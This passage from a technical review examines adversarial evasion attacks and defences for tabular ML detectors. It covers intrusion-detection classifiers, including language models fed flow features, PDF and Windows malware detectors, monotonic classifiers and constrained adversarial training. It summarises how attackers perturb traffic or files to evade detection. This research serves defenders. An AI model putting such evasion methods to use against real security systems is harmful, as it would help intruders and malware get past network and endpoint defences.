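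The targets were seven language models. For each flow, Li turned the features into a short text and asked the model to name the type of traffic. The attacker prepared the altered flows using an XGBoost model and never queried the target. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, of a version of PGD. It includes LightGBM, another tree ensemble, for comparison.

| Dataset | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable | Language models | LightGBM |
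|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 9 | 12 | 28.6 | 32.0 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 11 | 15 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 69.1 | 47.8 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 30.8 | 44.1 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 | 54.0 | 7.5 |

Freezing the features outside the attacker's direct control did not make these models safe. The share of features an attacker controls also does not predict how often attacks succeed. Attackers controlled about half the features on NSL-KDD and a third on RT-IoT2022, but succeeded almost twice as often on RT-IoT2022.

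The rates overstate how many attacks would go unnoticed, because any wrong label counts as a success. A benign flow labeled malicious counts, and so does a flood mistaken for a port scan, although both would raise an alarm. The rates for malicious flows alone were higher, from 39% to 78%, but they still include attacks mistaken for other types of attack.

The altered flows could also be impossible. Li did not recalculate derived features or round values that must be whole numbers, so a flow might show a sender sending 3.27 packets. On NSL-KDD, rounding made no difference at the smallest budget but lowered the attack's success rate by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 or more.

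### Success that hardly depends on the budget

Success rates rose little when Li increased the attack budget fiftyfold, although an attack should become more successful as its budget grows. The next table gives the success rates against language models, in per cent.

| Dataset | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 27.4 | 29.1 | 28.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 34.5 |
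| CIC-IDS-2018 | 70.9 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 46.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The CIC-IDS-2018 figures all exceed the 69.1% average in the previous table, so they probably leave out one of the models.

Part of the explanation may be that even the smallest budget was large. Li scaled each feature by its full range in the training data. If byte counts range up to 100,000, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker add 1,000 bytes, which would triple a flow of 500 bytes. A budget of 0.15 would add 15,000 bytes and make the flow 31 times as large. Zaro's budget of 0.2 only lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, so numerically similar budgets allow very different attacks.

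The flat results may also mean that the models were reacting to any disturbance, not specifically to the changes the attack chose. This is plausible because Li started PGD from a random point within the budget and estimated gradients by moving each feature by a thousandth of its range. On a tree ensemble, many of those estimates may have been zero, as they were for ZOO on the phishing detector. The attack would then have left those features at their random starting values.

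A control can test this by changing the same features at random within the same budget, without using a model to choose the direction. Li ran such a control for a single language model, LLaMA3-8B, on two datasets at a budget of 0.15.

| Dataset and text format | Attack minus random changes | Attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-IoT2022, usual format | +16 points | 60.7% | 45.2% |
| HIKARI-2021, usual format | +4 points | 12.6% | 8.9% |
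| RT-IoT2022, JSON | −1.5 points | – | – |
| HIKARI-2021, JSON | −12 points | – | – |

In the usual text format, random changes were about three quarters as successful as the attack. When Li presented the same features in JSON, a standard data format, random changes were more successful than the attack. Li takes the attack's advantage in the usual format as evidence that it finds features the language model relies on. This is reasonable, but most of the attack's success in that format didn't require knowing which features those were.

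The other three datasets had no control, including CIC-IDS-2018, which had the highest success rate. The results for the two datasets with a control are also hard to reconcile with the main results. On HIKARI-2021, the attack's average success rate against LLaMA3-8B was 45.8% in the main experiment but only 12.6% in the experiment with the control.

The main test in Li's later paper, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, makes one random change to each flow's directly controllable features and keeps the derived features consistent with it. At a budget of 0.15, LLaMA3-8B still ranked the correct label first for 92% of flows on HIKARI-2021. It did so for only 32% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 15% on RT-IoT2022, where its accuracy on unaltered flows had been about 99%. With five classes, guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

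XGBoost showed the same contrast between the datasets, so turning numbers into text can't be the whole cause. Li's XGBoost result also differs strikingly from Zaro's, where the model detected 99.9% of flows after random changes. Li's experiment made much larger changes and required the model to choose between several classes, and either could explain the difference.

Training seems to matter as well. In the companion paper, Li had models classify many noisy copies of each flow and take a majority vote, which can produce a certificate. Models trained only on ordinary flows gave correct, certified answers for 14% to 57% of flows from two datasets, compared with 68% to 100% for models whose training included noisy copies. The first models probably failed largely because their training data had no such noisy values.

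### What a random-noise control adds

Nassiri and colleagues ran a random-noise control for every model, dataset and budget. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which predict from labelled example rows without separate training for each task. The data came from CIC-IDS2017 and from N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household devices. The attacker could change every feature.

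They trained a neural network to imitate each model's outputs, ran PGD on the imitation, and tested the altered flows on the original model. As a control, they changed each feature by a random amount within the same budget. They defined the gap as the attack's success rate minus that of the random changes.

On CIC-IDS2017, PGD's success rate against TabICL exceeded that of random noise by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at 0.50. The model failed under almost any change of the larger size, so PGD's success rate alone would make the attack look more effective than it was. On N-BaIoT, TabICL's gap instead grew from 0.1 to 51 points.

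The choice of direction clearly mattered for XGBoost, whose largest gap was 38.5 points on CIC-IDS2017 and 52 points on N-BaIoT. At a budget of 0.50 on N-BaIoT, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of flows, while noise succeeded on 26.1%.

The comparison slightly favours the attack. Nassiri and colleagues drew the noise uniformly from the whole permitted range, so it moved each feature by half the budget on average, while PGD could move every feature by the full budget. Zaro's random-sign control is stricter because it always uses the full budget.

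A small gap should not reassure a defender, because an attacker who can succeed with random changes needs neither a substitute model nor any knowledge of the detector. The control helps identify the cause. A large gap means that the attack has found a particular weakness, while a small gap with a high success rate suggests that the altered flows look unlike anything in the training data. A check for impossible values might catch some of those flows.

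### Why the XGBoost results are not comparable

Zaro's XGBoost model withstood almost every attack when 40 features were frozen, while Nassiri and colleagues fooled theirs far more often when all features were free. Both experiments used CIC-IDS2017, but they differ in many other ways, so the frozen features may not explain the gap.

| | Zaro | Nassiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Free features | 42 of 82 | all 75 |
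| Strong single features | kept | seven removed before training |
| Training data | about 121,000 flows | 2,000 flows |
| XGBoost settings | 300 trees, depth 8 | defaults |
| Budget scale | standard deviations of logarithms | standard deviations of raw values |
| Detection threshold | 1% false alarms | the model's usual prediction |
| What counts as success | a malicious flow escapes detection | any correct prediction changes |
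| Attacks on XGBoost | transfer, direct and exact search | transfer only |

The removal of the seven features may be especially important. Nassiri and colleagues dropped them because they might be shortcuts that work only on this dataset, but four were the server-side features that may have protected Zaro's trees. Even if Nassiri and colleagues had frozen all the remaining server-side features, their model could not have relied on those four.

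The type of attack does not explain the difference. Nassiri and colleagues succeeded using only transferred attacks, the weaker approach, while Zaro's transferred attacks had almost no effect on XGBoost. The cause must be the features the attacker could change, the data, the model, the budget or the definition of success, but we can't tell which from the two papers.

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) found that XGBoost also failed when most features were free. They summarised each flow in the UNSW-NB15 traffic with 29 features and froze only six, such as the protocol. The 23 free features included the server's traffic counts. When their attack moved each malicious flow 20% of the way towards the average benign flow, XGBoost's detection rate fell from 99.9% to about 45%.

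This attack did not search for weaknesses, and moving further sometimes made it less successful. For example, XGBoost detected more flows at 40% of the way than at 20%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the same flows, kept an F1 score of at least 0.88 at every strength up to 70%, but XGBoost's fell as low as 0.62. The language model was more robust here, whereas the tree ensemble was more robust in Li's experiment on RT-IoT2022. Atif and Ali did not run their attack with the server's features frozen, so their results don't isolate the effect of freezing either.

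All of these experiments edited rows of data. Ennaji and colleagues describe an attack on live traffic under a stricter form of the same limit, since it can alter only outgoing packets, as it sends them. It predicts how the flow's features will develop and uses reinforcement learning to choose among permitted changes to the next packet. Against most of the classifiers tested, at least 64.2% of attempts succeeded. The attacker does not have to assume that the server's features stay fixed, because the real server supplies them.

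## Malware and traffic detectors built on features the attacker cannot easily change

Zaro's tree ensembles may have resisted attack because many of their splits used features the attacker could not change, although Zaro did not test this. A defender can also deliberately build a detector on features the attacker cannot easily change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two ways to do so. One is to extract only features that are hard for the attacker to change and use any kind of model. The other is to extract features that the attacker can only increase and use a model whose score never falls when a feature rises.

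### What a malicious PDF file cannot do without

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. They define a conserved feature as one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the file's malicious function. This differs slightly from a frozen feature, since an attacker can delete the script that carries out an attack, but the file is then harmless.

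To find conserved features, Tong and colleagues tested which parts malicious files need:

1. Delete one object, such as a script, from a malicious file.
2. Open the file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does. If the malicious behaviour remains, the feature is not conserved.
3. If the behaviour has stopped, put an object from a benign file in the gap and test again. If the malicious behaviour returns, the feature is not conserved.
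4. Repeat this for every object in a set of malicious files. Drop a feature if the files that can do without it outnumber those that need it by at least three to one.

Very few features were conserved. SL2013 had 8 out of 6,087 and Hidost had 7 out of 961; both detectors record how the objects in a PDF are linked. PDFRate-B, which checks for keywords and other content, had 4 out of 135. Four of SL2013's eight conserved features involve JavaScript, which many malicious PDFs use to run code. Others, such as the link to the file's pages, are also common in benign files.

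Ordinary feature selection would have missed most of the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved features. Features that separate the training data well often reflect an attacker's carelessness, such as leaving out the author's name, which a more careful attacker can easily fix.

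### Conserved features alone or with the rest

The main test used EvadeML, an attack that edits real PDF files and checks in a sandbox that they are still malicious. It got 84 of 100 malicious files past SL2013. A model that used only the eight conserved features detected all 100, but it was much less accurate on unaltered files. With its threshold set to flag 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of malicious ones.

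Another attack exploited a flaw in the software that computes PDFRate's features. The malicious parts were still in the files, but the software no longer registered them, so a model that used only the four conserved features missed every file. Sandbox tests can therefore show that malware needs an object, but they cannot guarantee that the detector will register it.

Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and using several rounds of adversarial training, with attacks that edited rows of data instead of real files. The table gives the percentage of the 100 files that each model still detected under EvadeML. The last three columns differ only in which features the training attacks were not allowed to change.

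| Detector | Original | Retrained, none frozen | Retrained, conserved features frozen | Retrained, only JavaScript features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 100 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 53 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Freezing the conserved features probably helps because it keeps the training labels correct. An attack that can change every feature can remove the malicious script from a row, which then describes a harmless file but is still labeled malicious. Models trained on such rows detected fewer unaltered malicious files at very low false-alarm rates, and freezing the conserved features reduced this drop.

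It is hard to predict which features to freeze. For SL2013, freezing only the JavaScript features worked better than freezing all the conserved ones, but for Hidost it worked much worse. The approach doesn't depend entirely on the conserved features. The retrained PDFRate-B detected 98% of files under the attack that had completely defeated the four-feature model, presumably because it could still use the other 131 features.

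### A score that cannot fall

Adding content to malware is often easier than removing it. A program can import a library it never uses, but ransomware can't avoid reading the files it encrypts. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the detector labels a program malicious and 0 if it labels it benign. The detector is monotonic if

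x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x.

Additions cannot help the attacker evade a monotone detector. Suppose the detector flags a program, so f(x) = 1, and the attacker turns x into x′ only by raising features. Then x ≤ x′, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) = 1, and the detector still flags the program. This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

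Two invented detectors illustrate the drawback of this protection. Each uses three yes-or-no features and raises an alarm when its score is 4 or more.

| Feature | Ordinary detector | Monotonic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes backups | +4 | +3 |
| Uses a packer, which hides a program's contents | +2 | +2 |
| Imports a common printing library | −4 | 0 |

The monotonic detector can't give the printing library a negative weight, because adding the library would then lower the score. The next table shows how the two detectors score four programs.

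| Program | Ordinary detector | Monotonic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that deletes backups and uses a packer | 6, alarm | 5, alarm |
| The same malware with the printing library added | 2, no alarm | 5, alarm |
| The same malware without the packer | 4, alarm | 3, no alarm |
| Honest backup program with all three features | 2, no alarm | 5, alarm |

The monotonic detector still flags the malware after the library is added, but it also raises a false alarm on the honest program. Changing its weights can't separate the two, because the malware with the library added has exactly the same features as the honest program, and any detector limited to these three features must treat them alike. In the third row, the attacker can still evade the monotonic detector by removing something, while the ordinary detector raises an alarm.

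### Choosing features that only go up

The proof applies only if the attacker really cannot lower any feature. Incer and colleagues reviewed 13 categories of features from an earlier detector and dropped five, including network addresses and header metadata, because attackers can easily change them or because they didn't fit the monotonic model. They also rewrote some of the others:

- **Packers.** The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packing tool, so switching tools would lower one feature and raise another. Incer and colleagues replaced these with one feature that is 1 if the program uses any packer.
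- **Counts.** They turned the number of files a program opens into yes-or-no features such as "at least 32". Opening more files can only switch these on.
- **Trusted signatures.** A digital signature from a company such as Microsoft suggests that a program is safe. Incer and colleagues set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing, on the assumption that malware authors can remove a signature but cannot obtain one.

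Averages and shares are harder to use in a monotonic detector. Gimenez and colleagues note that histograms are typically not monotonic. If a histogram records shares, adding content of one kind lowers the share of every other kind. Similarly, a sender can lower the mean packet size in a network flow by adding small packets. A monotonic traffic detector would have to use totals instead or leave such features out.

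### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues evaluated their monotonic detector using more than a million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a scanning service, between 2011 and 2014. They trained it on earlier scans and tested it on later ones, at five different dates. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it found 61.9% of the malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. They describe this drop of almost 13 points as the trade-off for security. But the ordinary detector also used all the original features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing features and how much from the monotonic rule.

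A defender can recover most of the lost detection by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one does. Incer and colleagues made each detector stricter to keep false alarms at about 1%. With no attack, the combination found 75.2% of the malware on average over the five dates, slightly more than the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic detector accounted for 56.0%, which an attacker cannot reduce by permitted changes, but an attacker could still disguise the remaining 19.2%. The guaranteed 56.0% is about six points lower than the monotonic detector achieves alone.

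Microsoft similarly added monotonic models to its antivirus service in late 2018 and ran them alongside its ordinary ones. The monotonic models found less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught.

Newer results for Android apps show that the detection performance lost by making a detector monotonic depends heavily on the kind of model. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious one. The table gives F1 scores (in per cent) without an attack and the success rate of a white-box attack for ordinary and monotonic versions of four kinds of detector.

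| Detector | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: attack success | Monotonic: F1 | Monotonic: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own design, lost about a fifth of its F1 score, while the standard neural network lost almost two thirds. The difference comes mainly from how the models combine features. A standard network adds up the contributions of an app's features, so it stays monotonic only if none of them is negative. MalSets converts each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the largest value of each across the app. If a suspicious permission has a value of 0.9 for one of these numbers and every added feature has at most 0.3, the maximum stays at 0.9. The final step adds up the maxima with non-negative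 weights, so the score cannot fall when the attacker adds features.

The constraint has to cover every step that could lower the score. When Herzog and colleagues limited only the last layer of the standard network to non-negative weights, the white-box attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. The network's F1 score also fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

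MalSets can also use any feature, including those that first appear after training, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. The extra features help because a monotonic detector cannot flag malware without also flagging any benign app that has all the same features and more, as in the example of the backup program. Herzog and colleagues found this overlap for 32% of the malware with the fixed list, but only 3% with every feature included.

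Monthly updates made the ordinary version of MalSets much harder to evade once apps altered by the attacker entered its training data. Its F1 score under attack was then 36.7%, close to the monotonic version's 38.4%. When the attacker also made the altered apps unlikely to be chosen for labelling, the ordinary version's score fell to 30.3%, while the monotonic version's did not change.

### When the attacker can also remove things

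Removing benign content doesn't help an attacker if that content has zero weight in the score, like the printing library in the example. But removing suspicious content can help. Removing the packer lowers the score from 5 to 3, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Herzog and colleagues tested only additions, and describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem.

Conserved features can extend the guarantee to some removals. Let x_C be the record that keeps only the conserved features of *x* and sets all the others to zero. If the attacker can add anything but must keep the conserved features, every altered record x′ satisfies x_C ≤ x′. A monotonic detector that flags x_C will therefore flag every x′. In the example, suppose the malware has to delete backups but can do without the packer. The conserved part scores 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so there is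 no guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 3 would provide the guarantee, but the detector would then flag every program that deletes backups.

Attackers can sometimes get valid signatures for malware. Microsoft reports that some malware authors impersonated registered businesses to get trusted code-signing certificates, and that LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues' rule counts only signatures from well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. A certificate in an obscure company's name would therefore not help the attacker, but one stolen from a listed signer would. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid this problem by ignoring certificates.

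### A traffic detector limited to five features

Network detectors can use the first approach, dropping every feature the attacker can change. Li tested this in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* with language models that classify flows from RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices.

The detector uses conformal prediction, which gives each flow a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Each label's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. Li scored the correct label of each of 300 labelled flows and used the 286th smallest score as the cut-off. The set for a new flow contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. This ensures that the set includes the correct label at least 95% of the time, provided that new flows resemble the 300, but an attacker who alters flows breaks that condition.

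Li removed the features that the attacker directly controls, along with everything calculated from them. To find the derived features, Li randomly varied the controlled ones, recalculated the rest of the row, and dropped every column that changed. Five features remained: the flow's duration and four that describe the packets the other side sent. If none of the five changes, the model's input and output stay the same, so the 95% guarantee still holds.

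The attack tried 20 random changes to each flow and kept the one that most reduced the model's probability for the correct label. The table gives the percentage of flows for which the model ranked the correct label first.

| Features | Model | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 fields | all three models | 99.4–99.6 | 5–12 |
| Free features removed, derived ones kept | LLaMA3-8B | 94.2 | 93.2 |
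| Free and derived features removed | LLaMA3-8B | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Free and derived features removed | Qwen3-8B | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Free and derived features removed | Mistral-7B | 92.2 | 92.2 |

The restricted models' inputs stayed identical in all 180 rounds of the attack, 20 in each of nine runs. This confirms that Li removed the right columns for this attack, but it is little evidence about real attackers, because the experiment did not allow changes to the five remaining columns. Duration is a doubtful feature to keep, since a sender can prolong a flow and Li's own general description of directly controllable features includes it. The attacker's requests can also affect what the other side sends.

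Even under attack, LLaMA3-8B was more accurate with the derived features (93.2%) than without them (85.7%). But the model has no robustness guarantee, and trying 20 random changes is a weak search. A more thorough attack might find changes to the derived features that do more damage.

### Padding, delay and a helper on the other side

Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NETGUISE*, tested a similar restriction against classifiers that identify encrypted traffic from at most the first 30 packets of a connection. The defender is a censor who wants to block certain applications, and the evader disguises traffic from those applications as traffic from a permitted one. The evader may only pad or delay packets, which leaves their number, order and direction unchanged.

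Restricting the classifier's use of features that padding and delay can directly change made it much harder to evade, but also substantially reduced its accuracy on unaltered traffic. The loss of accuracy is unsurprising because encryption hides the content of packets, leaving their sizes and timing among the few clues to the application. Letting the classifier observe more packets before deciding also greatly reduced evasion and kept accuracy on unaltered traffic high, but the censor has to store more data and decide later. A defender who can wait may therefore not need to give up the informative features.

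NetGuise also shows how an attacker can change features of the traffic sent by the other side. The evader works with a relay beyond the censor, and the relay pads and delays the packets it sends back. A detector built on the assumption that the evader cannot change the sizes and timing of incoming packets would be wrong here. The same problem could arise with a botnet, whose operator may control both the infected computer and the server that sends it commands. Treating the server's features as fixed makes more sense when the server is the victim.

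### When dropping features is worth it

Whether to drop the free features depends on how much accuracy they provide and how often attackers exploit them. Dropping them cost Kireev and colleagues almost no accuracy on Twitter bots but a great deal on loans. For traffic, Li's results for Qwen3-8B allow a rough calculation. The full model was right on 99.4% of unaltered flows and 6.2% of attacked ones, while the restricted model was right on 91.3% of both. If a share *q* of all flows comes from an attacker like Li's, the full model's overall accuracy is

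99.4 − 93.2q

This equals 91.3 when *q* is about 8.7%.

| Share of flows attacked | Full model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 91.3% |

The full model has higher overall accuracy when attacks are rare. But the share of attacked flows depends partly on the model, because attackers have more reason to alter their traffic when the model is easy to fool. Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although a missed intrusion may do far more harm than a false alarm.

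The restricted model is less attractive if attackers can change the frozen features indirectly. Suppose they could influence the duration and the server's replies enough to cut the restricted model's accuracy on attacked flows to 45%. The restricted model would then be better only if attackers altered more than about 17% of all flows. Because it uses only five features, it would also have few unaffected ones to rely on. A defender can limit this risk by training models on separate groups of features and letting them vote, so that an attacker who manipulates one group does not control the whole decision.

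## Adversarial training with realistic constraints

A defender can keep the features an attacker can change and train the model on records altered by simulated attacks. This is adversarial training, which a 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found to be the most widely used defence for tabular models. Constraints limit the attacker however the model was trained. They can also be applied to the attacks used in training, so that the model learns only from records that could exist.

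### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss *L* small on average. Adversarial training first lets an attack make each record as hard as possible:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training records *x* with labels *y*, and S(x) is the set of changes the attack may make. For images, S(x) usually contains every change within the budget. With realistic constraints, it contains only those that also leave the frozen features unchanged and produce a record that satisfies every rule.

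Take the earlier loan of 10,000 dollars, and suppose the borrower did not repay it. One training step could run as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. The model gives the loan an 80% chance of default. The attack lowers the amount to 9,000 dollars and recalculates the monthly instalment. The model's estimate falls to 40%.
2. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it rises from 0.22 to 0.92.
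3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered record, which keeps the label "not repaid".
4. The attack starts afresh on the next records, because the adjusted model may have new weaknesses.

Keeping the original label on an altered example is safe for stolen-card fraud but less so for a loan application, since someone who borrows less may really be more likely to repay.

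If the attack's search produces impossible records during training, the model may lose accuracy by learning to classify inputs that will never occur. The search can also miss valid changes, and the model then doesn't learn to resist them.

Realistic attacks are also slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. In their own tests, PGD took 0.12 seconds to alter a botnet record, while FENCE, which obeys the feature constraints, took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds and an attack that edits real program files took 45 seconds. *DeepTrust* (2025) saves time on Android malware by carrying the accumulated changes over from one training step to the next.

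### TabularBench with and without adversarial training

The largest comparison dates from 2024. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, trained more than 200 neural networks and attacked them with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search. Their benchmark, TabularBench, has five datasets:

| Data | Features | Rules between features |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |
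| Lending Club loans | 28 | 9 |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 |
| Windows malware | 24,222 | 7 |

They used the five types of network from the earlier CAA experiments. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN adjusts how strongly it penalises each weight, STG learns to ignore some features, and VIME learns partly by filling in hidden values. The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent under CAA, first after standard training and then after adversarial training.

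| Network | Botnet | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

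(The paper's summary table gives 50.3 for the standard STG on intensive-care data, the same as VIME's figure beside it. The detailed results give 63.8, which also matches the earlier CAA paper.)

Adversarial training can protect a model far better than feature constraints alone. The attacker had to obey the constraints in every test. With the constraints alone, RLN had a robust accuracy of zero on the loan data, and adversarial training raised it to 63.0%. Without an attack, the trained RLN identified 69.5% of the risky loans, so CAA made it miss only a few more.

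On malware data, CAA rarely succeeded against any network, and robust accuracy was between 92% and 99% with either kind of training. These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because CAA edits rows of data rather than the programs a malware author would edit.

### Robustness bought with false alarms

TabularBench measures accuracy only on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing sites or risky loans. A model can therefore score 100% by raising an alarm every time. The detailed results also give ordinary accuracy over both classes and the share of alarms that are correct, and the models' performance looks considerably different on these measures. All figures are percentages, before and after adversarial training.

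| Model and data | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME, botnet | 40.8 → 94.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| RLN, loans | 0.0 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 62.8 | 31.8 → 30.9 |
| RLN, phishing | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.5 → 93.3 | 94.5 → 91.7 |
| STG, phishing | 58.0 → 90.0 | 92.0 → 86.2 | 90.8 → 81.2 |
| TabNet, phishing | 11.0 → 91.8 | 94.6 → 70.0 | 95.4 → 62.6 |
| STG, loans | 53.6 → 12.1 | 64.6 → 78.8 | 31.7 → 43.2 |

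The first three rows show large, real gains in robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. STG's gain on phishing is also real, but the share of legitimate addresses it flags rose from about 9% to 22%. TabNet has the highest robust accuracy on phishing mainly because it flags about 59% of legitimate addresses. On intensive-care data, TabNet's ordinary accuracy after adversarial training was 10.4%, because it predicted death for almost every patient.

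STG failed in the opposite way on loans. After adversarial training, it flagged only about 17% of the loans that borrowers did not repay, down from 66%. Its ordinary accuracy still went up, because about 80% of borrowers repay and a model that approved everyone would be right that often.

Simonetto and colleagues also added artificial rows to the training data. They trained five generative models to imitate each dataset and tested a simpler method, Cutmix, which combines half the features of one row with half the features of another from the same class. Cutmix can pair one applicant's loan with another's instalment, so its rows may violate the constraints. It was still the best method in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, more than any of the generative models.

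No method improved robustness in every case. With rows from the TVAE generator, adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy on loans from 10.4% to 66.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. With rows from another generator, GOGGLE, RLN's robust accuracy on the same data fell from 63.0% to 32.0%.

Some combinations failed completely but still ranked well. In a 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the top STG model on botnet data had a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. An STG with standard training and no artificial rows had a robust accuracy of 95.3%, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct.

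### Which results are about constraints

In one comparison, TabularBench isolates the effect of constraints by running two versions of the attack, one that follows the constraints and one that ignores them. On botnet data, the standard TabNet had a robust accuracy of 96.1% against the version that ignored the constraints and 0% against the version that followed them. For RLN on phishing data, the figures were 90.1% and 10.8%. The gap arises because invalid records count as failed attacks, not because the constraints made the models weaker.

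As in the earlier CAA tests, robustness varied widely among networks under the same constraints. On the loan data, robust accuracy after adversarial training ranged from 0% to 70.3%. This range reflects differences in architecture and in how well training worked, including cases where a network learned to flag almost everything or almost nothing.

TabularBench compares adversarial training with standard training. It does not test whether the attacks used in training need to satisfy the feature constraints, because it does not compare training on valid adversarial examples with training on invalid ones.

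Later researchers have reused its data. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) presents an attack that fools a network on the loan data as often as existing constrained attacks do, while breaking the rules by much less. TabularBench rejects records that break a rule even slightly, so an attack like this could lower some of the 2024 scores.

### Training on records that cannot exist

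Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic attacks, which take less compute, are good enough for adversarial training. They trained models for text, botnets and malware on either realistic or unrealistic attacks, then tested the models against realistic ones.

For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD, whose records all violated the feature constraints, and the realistic one was FENCE, which produced only valid records. The malware test used AIMED, which edits Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent against the realistic attack.

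| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 75.4–76.8 | 95.2 |

Training the botnet detectors on impossible records from PGD protected them as well as training on valid records from FENCE, and it reduced ordinary performance less. On Virut, the chance that the detector ranked a malicious record above a benign one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training with PGD, and to 71.9% after training with FENCE. However, the perfect scores come from tests against FENCE attacks only, and an evolutionary search such as MoEvA2 might still find changes that evade the detectors.

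The malware result shows that training on examples that satisfy the known rules between features is not enough for robustness either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on records from MoEvA2, all of which satisfied those rules. Its robust accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly lower than with no adversarial training. Raising the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

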